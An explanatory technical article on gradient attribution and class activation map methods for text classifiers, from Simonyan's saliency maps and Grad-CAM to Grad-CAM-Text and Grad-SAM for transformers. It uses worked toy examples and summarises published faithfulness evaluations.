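# Class activation maps and gradient attribution for text classifiers, and why their signals mix

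## Text classifiers, gradients and word highlights

Gradient attribution explains a neural network's output by measuring how that output responds to small changes in the input. Class activation maps weight the activations of one of the network's inner layers by their importance for a class. Both methods usually produce a heatmap for an image and coloured words for a text, with the strongest colour on the words that score highest. Researchers devised both for image classifiers and later applied them to text, mostly so that developers could find out why a review was classified as negative, or whether a classifier relies on a word it should ignore. The colours are easy to read, but each represents a single number, which in a trained text model can combine several influences that the colour doesn't show separately.

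A text classifier assigns a text to one of several classes, such as positive and negative reviews. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers set during training. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) describes an early film-review classifier with a vocabulary of 29,493 tokens and ten numbers per embedding. The network's layers combine the embeddings into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

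### A classifier small enough to do by hand

Three words and two classes are enough to show the trouble. Give "superb" the embedding (3, 0), "dull" the embedding (−1, 1) and "film" the embedding (1, 1). The classifier adds up the embeddings of a text and takes the dot product of the sum with a weight vector for each class: (1, −1) for positive, (0, 1) for negative. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results.)

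For the text "superb dull film", the embeddings add up to (3, 2). The positive logit is 1×3 + (−1)×2 = 1 and the negative logit is 0×3 + 1×2 = 2. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.27 for positive and 0.73 for negative, so the classifier labels the text negative.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists one slope for each number in the embedding: the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. Attribution uses the same backward calculation as training, but continues past the weights to the embeddings and leaves the weights unchanged. In the toy example, raising the first number of "superb" from 3 to 3.1 raises the positive logit from 1 to 1.1, a slope of 1. Raising the second number from 0 to 0.1 instead lowers the logit from 1 to 0.9, a slope of −1. The gradient at "superb" is therefore (1,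 −1).

The gradient at "dull" and at "film" is also (1, −1), because the classifier adds the embeddings together before it applies any weights. A small change to the sum has the same effect whichever token it comes from. The length of this vector, the gradient norm, is √2, or about 1.41, for all three words, so a heatmap of gradient norms would give "superb", "dull" and "film" the same shade.

Yet the three words affect the positive logit very differently. Removing "superb" lowers it from 1 to −2, removing "dull" raises it to 3, and removing "film" leaves it at 1.

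| Token | Embedding | Gradient of positive logit | Gradient norm | Contribution to positive logit | Contribution to negative logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3 | 0 |
| dull | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | −2 | 1 |
| film | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole text | (3, 2) | | | 1 | 2 |

The gradient columns show sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. The last two columns show contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the token being there, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline here is a zero vector in the token's place. A contribution has to be reported with its baseline, because a different baseline gives a different number. Compared with a text that has "dull" in place of "superb", for example, "superb" contributes 5 to the positive logit, because the swap removes the 3 it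 added and adds the −2 from a second "dull".

In most of the literature on text models, an attribution is a number for each token that measures the token's part in a particular output. People use the term for both sensitivities and contributions. *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution for language models, gives the usual intuition that a token is important if changing it would change the output a lot. In the toy example, a small change to "film" moves the positive logit exactly as much as a small change to "superb" does, but "film" contributes nothing to that logit.

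*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because its slope is 10 rather than 1.05. But the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000 (the paper mistakenly prints $1,000), so ranking by contribution reverses the order. The paper adds that the two kinds of attribution converge when the model is linear, which is true only in a limited sense. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, and multiplying that gradient by the input gives the contribution, but the two rankings can still disagree,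 as they do in both this example and the toy example.

The distinction goes by several names. Ancona and colleagues speak of local and global attribution. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, propose "sensitivity" and "saliency" and use these terms to sort the methods for text. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, while the dot product of gradient and embedding estimates each word's effect on the prediction. That product recovers the contributions exactly in the toy model but only approximates them in a deep one. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, notes that the two quantities have different units. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output, so they are no more comparable than a speed and a distance. The paper gives the example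 of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are zero, the slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the cosine term supplies the whole output.

This also happens outside hand-made examples. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression in which the gradient gave three variables with linear effects a relevance of almost exactly one across cases, regardless of how each variable affected the individual prediction. The gradient can also miss an input that matters. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), an input raises the output from 0 to 1, where the function becomes flat, so the gradient there is zero even though the input caused the entire change.

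### From pixels to words

Gradient heatmaps began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes and computed the gradient of one class's score with respect to every pixel. They displayed the absolute values, taking the largest of the three channels for colour pictures. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. The method was attractive partly because it was fast, since a gradient map takes one backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier slid a grey square across the picture and rerun the network at every position, as Bau (2024) recounts in *Salience Maps*, which takes hundreds of runs for a single image.

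The maps were informative enough for Simonyan and colleagues to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though their network was never trained on object positions. To justify the maps, they start from a linear classifier, where they argue that the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance, and then treat the deep network as roughly linear near a given picture. In a linear image classifier, every pixel has its own weight, so the weights at least rank the pixels, although a heavily weighted pixel with the value zero adds nothing to the score. The toy text classifier is also linear, but its tokens share one set of weights, so the gradient is the same for every token and cannot rank them.

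The first uses on text followed within a year or so. To find the most informative words and sentences in film reviews, Denil and colleagues ran their classifier on a review, inverted its prediction, and took the gradient of the training loss with the inverted prediction as the correct label. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), a later version of the work, gives the resulting score for a single word as the absolute value of the dot product between the word's gradient and its embedding. One of the earliest gradient-based word scores was therefore closer to an unsigned contribution than to a sensitivity, although the paper explains it as a sensitivity that shows which words need the least change to affect the score most.

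To test the extracts, they trained a separate, simpler classifier on whole reviews and used it to label shortened ones. It was right on 83.0% of full reviews, 82.8% when given only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% when given a random fifth. This is a good result for a summariser, and it shows that the chosen sentences express the review's sentiment. But it is weak evidence that the original network relied on those sentences, because a different model did the labelling.

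Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the Simonyan method to sentiment classifiers more directly, taking the absolute value of the gradient for each number in each embedding. They define this measure using the class score, but their plots show the gradient of the loss. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks put most of the weight on "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the map for their simplest recurrent network, which reads the words one after another, highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, even though it confidently classified the second clause as positive when that clause stood alone. It must therefore have used the first clause, which the map did not highlight. Li and colleagues took this as a limit of the method and suggested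 that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation in a highly non-linear model.

### Faithful highlights and plausible ones

That example is convincing because somebody checked the map against the model's behaviour. A reader who saw only a well-placed highlight on "hate" would have had no reason to check. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A word highlight is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model used.

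Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that highlights can be useful without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would still not reflect the classifier's reasoning, since they are picked at random. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measurements of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether a highlight matched the model's reasoning would not need the highlight.

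The usual check is a deletion test, which removes or replaces the highlighted tokens and measures the change in the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. It measures plausibility by overlap with the human marks, and uses a deletion test to measure faithfulness. The resulting score, comprehensiveness, is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus the probability of that class after the highlighted passage is removed. A companion measure, sufficiency, tests whether the highlighted passage alone is enough to reach the answer. On the toy text, the predicted class is negative, with a probability of 0.73. Deleting "dull" lowers that to 0.12, a comprehensiveness of 0.61. Deleting "superb" raises it to 0.98, so a map that highlighted "superb" as the reason for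 the negative verdict would score below zero.

Deletion is less reliable in a trained network than in the toy. The toy adds up embeddings, which works equally well for two words or three, but a trained network may never have seen anything like a text with words missing. Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability can then drop because the input is strange, even if no important word was removed. Heatmaps also assume that the parts of a text contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit without endorsing. The toy satisfies it exactly and some real models come close, though deeper ones do not. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on film reviews and found that it behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its share whatever the context.

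In those deeper models, the gradient differs between tokens and carries some information. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, deleted words from newsgroup posts by setting their vectors to zero, in order of their squared gradient norms. The accuracy of a convolutional classifier fell considerably faster than it did under random deletion. But on recurrent sentiment classifiers, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) found the unsigned gradient worse than random at identifying words that count against a class. Arras and colleagues note that the squared norm is "not directly related to the amount of evidence" for a class.

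The way the backward pass computes gradients suggests why a score can be informative but still mix signals. Ancona and colleagues write the slope of an output with respect to an input as a sum over every path connecting them. Each term is the product of the weights and local slopes along one path. Their formula covers networks without multiplicative units, but in a transformer, the design behind current language models, the chain rule has the same form with more kinds of path. Suppose one number in the embedding of "superb" raises the positive logit along one path with a slope of 4 and lowers it along another with a slope of 3. The gradient for that number is 1, the same as if there were a single path with a slope of 1. In the toy example, only one path connects each number to each logit, so the gradient is simply the class weights. In a deep model, each token's gradient combines many paths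 and doesn't show what each one contributed.

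## From image heatmaps to convolutional text classifiers

A late layer has fewer paths to the output than the input does, so starting there reduces the mixing. A class activation map starts at the last convolutional layer of an image network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that a class score divides exactly among the grid positions if the network does very little after this layer.

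### Splitting a class score over positions

In their design, the network averages each filter's grid into a single number, a step known as global average pooling. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds the products. Write fₖ(p) for the activation of filter k at position p, and wₖ for the weight that connects filter k to the class of interest. Zhou and colleagues leave out the constant division by the number of positions, so the pooled value of filter k is Σₚ fₖ(p). The class score is then:

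S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The second step only reorders the addition, which turns a sum over filters into a sum over positions. The inner sum, M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p), is the class activation map. Its values sum exactly to the logit if the linear layer has no bias (a constant added to the score whatever the input). Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it barely affected classification.

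The toy classifier for "superb dull film" has the same structure, so its contributions of 3, −2 and 0 to the positive logit are a class activation map. But in a deep network, the exact division applies only to the activations of the last convolutional layer. Each of these activations depends on a whole patch of the picture, whose pixels the layers below have already mixed. Zhou and colleagues produce a heatmap by enlarging the map, which is 14 by 14 cells for two of their three main networks, to the size of the picture. This assumes that each activation mostly reflects the part of the picture underneath it.

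The method requires a network with this design. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from existing networks and retrained what was left, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The maps located objects quite well, although the networks had not been trained on object positions. Zhou and colleagues tested this by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum and comparing it with the true box, with five guesses per picture. The best network had a localization error of 43.0% on the ImageNet validation pictures, against 50.6% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues on a network of the same family. On the test pictures, with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, the error fell to 37.1%. AlexNet, an older network trained on true boxes, had an error of 34.2%, and a fully supervised network of the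 same family as theirs had 26.7%.

They also tried max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation of each filter. The localization error on the validation set rose from 43.0% to 45.3%, while classification accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to max pooling rewarding a network for finding one distinctive part of an object, rather than all of them as averaging does. Text classifiers commonly use max pooling.

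### Weights from averaged gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. When several layers follow the last convolutional layer, no single weight connects a filter to a class, so they compute a substitute from the gradient. They take the gradient of the class logit with respect to every activation in the layer, then average it over the Z positions of each filter's grid. The average, αₖ, becomes the weight of filter k:

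αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p))

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.

For the design of Zhou and colleagues, Grad-CAM gives the same weights as the original map, up to a constant factor. If the pooling is a true average over Z positions, raising one activation by a small amount raises the logit by wₖ/Z times that amount. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, and so is its average. The factor 1/Z disappears when software scales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a strict generalisation of the original map. This is true of the weights, but the original map has no ReLU, and once the ReLU removes the negative values, the map no longer adds up to the logit.

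Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to Grad-CAM because they wanted only the regions that support the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects. Multiplying the gradients by −1 first gives a map of the regions that count against the class. Their comparison gives mixed support for keeping the signs. Removing the ReLU raised the localisation error on a single guess from 59.65% to 74.98%, but taking the absolute value of every gradient, which discards its sign, lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test is a weak check of whether a map can tell classes apart.

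In the main comparison, on VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a single-guess localization error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for the original class activation map and 61.12% for plain gradient maps. With five guesses, the original map had a slightly lower error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM. But the network rebuilt to produce the original map was worse at naming the object, with a classification error of 33.40% instead of 30.38%.

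All these figures measure whether a map covers the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 pictures and recorded how far the score fell. The rank correlation between the falls and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original map, both weak. A more persuasive result came from a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and most of the doctors in the training pictures were men, while almost all the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses raised accuracy on a balanced test from 82% to 90%.

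### One weight for a whole channel

Averaging the gradient distorts the map only when the gradient varies across positions, as it usually does when the later layers are fully connected. Suppose a filter has activations 2 and 1 at two positions, and a later layer weights them by 4 and 0. The score is 8, all of it from the first position. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 2 and produces the map (4, 2), which highlights the second position even though it adds nothing to the score. If the weights are 4 and −4, the score is 4, but the average weight is zero and the map is blank.

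Draelos and Carin (2020) describe the general problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Each filter's part of a Grad-CAM map can only copy or invert the pattern of its activations, so the map loses any rescaling or change of sign at individual positions. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the filters. In the two examples above, it gives (8, 0) and (8, −4), whose entries add up to the correct scores.

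Non-linear layers cause a further loss that HiResCAM doesn't repair. Suppose a later unit adds the two activations, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. For activations of 2 and 1, it outputs 1. The gradient is 1 at both positions, so multiplying each gradient by its activation gives 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The values in the map therefore may not add up to the score. The gradient can also be zero at an activation that mattered if the function is flat there, just as it can at the input.

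*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) supports the objection to shared weights with a theorem and an experiment, both on image models. The theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, where all the weights connecting the lower half of the image to the output are set to zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is still positive wherever the image contains anything, including in the disconnected half.

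The theorem is less damning than it sounds. With random weights, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average must be above zero. The theorem describes an average over random networks, not any trained one, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues give this as its main limitation.

Their experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a variant of VGG-16 with a permanent block on the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels, about 24% of the picture. Its top-five accuracy was 87.0%, against 90.4% without the block. They then made two sets of pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blocked part. In a shorter version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) report how much of each map's strength fell in the blocked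 part, measured as the vector length of that part divided by that of the whole map, times 100. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other. An even map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but it should have scored zero. Six other methods scored between 18.5 and 55.8, and HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets.

### From pixels to n-grams

A convolutional text classifier slides its filters along the sentence, and each filter covers the full embeddings of n consecutive tokens, an n-gram. Yuan, Wu and Xiang (2017), in *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, explain why the image method needs changing for text. A text's embeddings can be stacked into a table that looks like a picture, with one row per word, but a rectangle cut out of it contains only parts of a few words' embeddings, which mean nothing to a reader.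 The map can therefore only have one value per word or per window of words.

Text also lacks the smoothness of an image. Enlarging a coarse heatmap blurs it, which matters little when neighbouring pixels belong to the same object, but neighbouring words can have opposite effects, as in "superb dull film". Words also can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, since the vocabulary has no slightly weaker version of "dull". A filter's activation does vary continuously, so a map built on filters partly avoids this problem. However, the map is harder to check by deleting words, because removing "dull" creates the two-word window "superb film", which the original text did not contain.

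Yuan and colleagues avoided multi-word windows by using filters one word wide. Each filter gives each word one activation, and the word's score is the sum of its activations times the class weights, as in a class activation map. They used the method to find sentiment words, words that mark a tweet as discriminatory and words typical of fake reviews. One-word filters make it easy to tell which word to highlight, but the classifier can't respond to "not good" as a phrase. Yuan and colleagues also apply the formula to networks with max pooling, where it no longer divides the class score exactly among the words. The formula counts every activation of a filter, but only the highest one reaches the output, so a word can be highlighted for an activation that pooling discarded.

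With wider filters, each window's score has to be assigned to the words in it. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (*Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning*, 2017) used windows of three, four and five words with average pooling. They computed the class activation map over windows and gave each word the average score of the windows that cover it. They padded both ends of the text with zeros so that every word falls in the same number of windows.

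To see the effect of this sharing, suppose a classifier uses two-word windows and "superb dull film" produces these scores for the positive class: 3 for padding plus "superb", 1 for "superb dull", −2 for "dull film", and 0 for "film" plus padding. Averaging the two windows that contain each word gives 2 for "superb", −0.5 for "dull" and −1 for "film". "Film" therefore looks like stronger evidence against the class than "dull" does, even though the window containing only "film" and padding scored zero. The word scores add up to 0.5, while the window scores add up to 2, because the windows that overhang the ends count only half. The overhang is negligible in a long review, but the leakage between neighbouring words still matters.

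The same leakage seems to appear in an example from Lee and colleagues, "this film is actually quite entertaining". The word scores rise steadily from 0.01 for "this" to 0.26 for "quite" and 0.35 for "entertaining". If the filters had given an equal score to every window containing "entertaining" and zero to all others, sharing alone would put "quite" at 74% of the score of "entertaining", and the published figure is 73%. For "actually", the same calculation gives 48% and the published figure is 62%, so that word may have added something of its own, though we can't tell from the heatmap whether it did.

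Lee and colleagues judged their maps mainly by whether the high-scoring words were emotional. On English film reviews, a classifier with fixed word embeddings had the lowest accuracy of five versions, 77.5%, yet many emotional words ranked high in its maps. A version that started from random embeddings reached 84.4%, but its maps highlighted the fewest emotional words. They count this in favour of the fixed embeddings. It could equally mean that the more accurate classifier used words a person would not have chosen, in which case its map was more informative despite being less appealing.

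### Grad-CAM-Text, step by step

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) adapted Grad-CAM to a more common text network, with max pooling and a hidden layer before the output. The network has 150 filters, 50 each for windows of two, three and four words. For each filter k, max pooling keeps only the value vₖ from the n-gram that matched the filter best. Fully connected layers then turn the 150 values into logits.

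The method starts after the pooling. For each filter, it takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to vₖ, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by vₖ:

Eₖ = max(∂S/∂vₖ, 0) × vₖ

A word's score is the sum of Eₖ over all filters whose chosen n-gram contains the word. The method then adds up the word scores in each chosen n-gram and shows the non-overlapping n-grams with the highest totals as the explanation. To find the counter-evidence, it replaces the maximum with a minimum and takes the absolute value.

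Because each filter now stands for one n-gram, there are no positions to average over, and the method can't colour a window that max pooling discarded. This makes it safer than Grad-CAM on images in that respect. However, the sharing rule gives each word the full effect of its n-gram instead of a portion, so a four-word n-gram with an effect of 1 adds 4 to the total, while a two-word n-gram with the same effect adds 2. Since the method ranks n-grams by their totals, it tends to favour longer ones.

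One published example is a review of kitchen tongs that the classifier called positive with a probability of 0.514. The top piece of evidence was "comfortably in my hand", but the review said the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The highlight may well be faithful to the classifier, since the best match for some filter was a four-word window that left out the negation, but a reader would take it for a mistake.

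### Clipping before or after the sum

Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's value by its derivative, adds up the products, and then sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM-Text sets negative derivatives to zero before adding, so it can give a different score for the same word. Suppose the n-grams selected for two filters both contain the word, with values of 2 and 1, and the filters' derivatives for the class are 1 and −3. Grad-CAM's total is 2×1 + 1×(−3) = −1, which it sets to 0. Grad-CAM-Text replaces the −3 with 0, so its total is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2.

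| Values of the two filters at the word | Signed sum | Clip the sum | Clip each derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping each derivative gives the top two words the same score, although one lowers the logit overall and the other raises it. Clipping the sum separates those two but gives the top and bottom words the same score, which hides the top word's evidence for the class. A developer who wants to know whether a word helped the class on balance can use the clipped sum, though the unclipped sum is better. Someone looking for any sign of the class in the text might prefer to clip first, as long as the evidence against the class is shown too. For the top word, that means showing the 3 against the class beside the 2 in favour.

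### What people could do with the highlights

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had people evaluate the method, along with six other methods and two random baselines. They used Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers in computer science, mathematics or physics. Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student with a suitable background answered each question about the abstracts. In total, 488 people took part. A correct answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5 respectively, and "no preference", where the task allowed it, scored 0.

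Participants did three tasks. In one, they saw the highlights of a good and a poor classifier that had made the same prediction, and chose the more reasonable classifier. In another, they saw only the top three pieces of evidence from a confident prediction and guessed the class. In the third, they saw an uncertain prediction with its class probabilities, along with three text fragments supporting the predicted class and three opposing it, and guessed the true class without reading the full text.

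Among the alternative methods, LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The decision-tree method trains a tree to imitate the classifier's last layers.

| Method | Pick the better classifier (reviews / abstracts) | Guess the class from evidence (reviews / abstracts) | Judge an unsure case (reviews / abstracts) |
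|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

Grad-CAM-Text did well only at helping people guess the predicted class. On the reviews it was not significantly worse than LIME, and it scored 0.66 even on texts that the classifier had got wrong, so participants often guessed the same wrong class from the fragments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this result to Grad-CAM's ability to separate classes. Clipping each derivative may also have helped, because it keeps counter-evidence out of the scores and leaves fragments that look typical of the class. But the classifier may not have relied on those fragments, so success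 on this task is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The highlights were of little use for picking the better classifier, which is the task closest to what a developer needs. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest on the reviews, at 0.07, but this was not significantly different from random highlighting, and participants hardly agreed. They also tended to prefer whichever classifier had more text highlighted. On reviews the classifier was unsure about, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.51 when the prediction was right and −0.42 when it was wrong, while random n-grams scored 0.54 and −0.55. Participants seem to have mostly followed the stated prediction, whatever fragments they were shown.

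### Heatmaps of legal sentences

Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020), in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, used Grad-CAM to compare word embeddings. They trained the same small convolutional network, with average pooling, on seven kinds of embedding, using two datasets. One contains sentences from 50 decisions on veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder, with each sentence labelled by its role, such as evidence, reasoning or citation. The other contains sentences from court judgments, graded by how much they help to interpret a particular provision of United States law.

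They defined two measures to use instead of inspecting heatmaps one by one. The first is the fraction of tokens whose score exceeds a set share of the map's maximum, which measures how widely the map spreads over the sentence. The second compares two classifiers on the same sentence by dividing the number of tokens that both maps select by the number that at least one selects.

At a threshold of 15% of the maximum, the average map on the veterans' decisions covered 53% of the tokens with general-purpose word2vec embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. It covered 67% with DistilBERT, a small transformer whose vectors depend on the surrounding words. Górski and colleagues suggest that the DistilBERT classifier takes more of the sentence into account. Context alone can't explain the difference, because the larger BERT model, which also uses context, covered only 48%.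 The standard deviations are also large, at around 30 points. Of the four pairs of embeddings compared, two word2vec-type sets, both trained on legal texts, gave the most similar maps, with an overlap of 0.65. The other pairs each combined a word2vec-type set with a transformer and had overlaps between 0.44 and 0.51.

Neither measure indicates whether a map is right or whether the classifier is accurate. A version of DistilBERT that Górski and colleagues trained themselves covered 47% of the tokens, almost the same as BERT, but its classifier got only 42% of the test sentences right, compared with 84% for BERT.

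Górski and colleagues did run one test that removed words. They listed the words that scored highly in the training sentences, then deleted all other words from the test sentences. Accuracy stayed at 70% with word2vec and 85% with DistilBERT. The result is less impressive because the list was long enough to leave most sentences coherent, and the one example in the paper lost only the word "unmistakable". They report no comparison with a random list of the same length, and they say the method needs systematic study.

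The transformer embeddings make this kind of map harder to interpret for another reason. In one of the paper's examples, which used word2vec, the strongest colour fell on "medical records" in a sentence correctly classified as evidence, and the vectors at those positions came from those two words alone. With BERT, the vector at "records" already contains information from the rest of the sentence. A high score there would mean that the classifier used that vector, but the information it used could have come from any word in the sentence.

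## Activation maps for transformers

Every layer of a transformer mixes information between tokens in this way, so no layer corresponds closely to the last convolutional layer of an image network. Adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer requires choosing which internal values to use as the map, where to take the gradient, and how to reduce thousands of values to one score per token. Published methods differ on all of these choices, and on whether the map shows counter-evidence.

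### What could replace the feature map

A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates the vectors in a stack of similar blocks. BERT-base, the version used in most early work, has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which sum to one over j for each i. The head's output at token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

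The block adds the combined output of its heads to its input vector, an addition called a skip connection. It then does the same with the output of a small feed-forward network. BERT puts an extra token, the classification token, in front of every text, and its classifier uses only that token's vector after the last block.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a transformer block that could supply the map. The paper covers image models, which use the same kind of block as text models but take small squares of the picture as tokens. Four of the six hold one vector per token: the two points where the block rescales its vectors, the output of the feed-forward network, and the output of the whole block. The other two are the attention weights and each head's output before the block combines the heads.

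Grad-CAM's formula is easiest to apply to token vectors, with tokens as positions and vector dimensions as filters. Attention weights have no filters, so the attention heads have to serve as filters instead. Each weight also belongs to a pair of tokens, so anyone adapting the formula must decide which pairs to count. One option is to keep only the classification token's attention weights on the words.

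The gradient can come from the classification token alone or from an average over the other tokens. After the last attention step, the other tokens can no longer affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and averaging them gives a blank map, even if those words mattered to the prediction. With six places in each block, two ways to take the gradient and 12 blocks, there are 144 possible maps for a standard vision transformer, not counting choices about heads or clipping.

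Researchers also disagree about which blocks to use. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the last attention layer, on the grounds that skip connections keep each position tied to the same token throughout the network. Most of the designs below combine several or all blocks.

### Grad-SAM: attention weights and clipped gradients

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, build their map from every attention weight in the network. Write Gᵢⱼ for the gradient of the class logit with respect to the weight Aᵢⱼ. The score of token j is the average of the following product over all blocks, all heads and all tokens i:

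Aᵢⱼ × max(Gᵢⱼ, 0)

A token therefore scores highly if other tokens attend to it strongly and the logit would rise if they attended to it more. Barkan and colleagues clip the gradients before averaging because they found that many attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient is tiny, but together these products can cancel the few large positive ones.

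To test the ranking, they trained BERT-base separately on film reviews (SST and IMDB), news topics (AgNews) and questions about a passage (MultiRC). They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each text, or 30% for IMDB, masked the rest, and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also removed parts of the formula to see which mattered.

| Score used to choose the tokens | AgNews | IMDB |
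|---|---|---|
| Full text, nothing masked | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Clipped gradient | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention weight × gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Attention weight × clipped gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from clipping the negative gradients, and the attention weights add little after that. The AgNews scores are also somewhat inflated, because Barkan and colleagues computed those maps for the correct class, so the choice of tokens already used the label that the model then had to predict.

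In a deletion test on SST, masking the 20% of tokens that Grad-SAM ranked highest caused a drop of 19.5 points, compared with 16.5 points when tokens were ranked by the classification token's attention. On AgNews, the simpler attention ranking did better, with a drop of 17.7 points compared with 14.0 for Grad-SAM, although Barkan and colleagues write that Grad-SAM outperformed the other methods.

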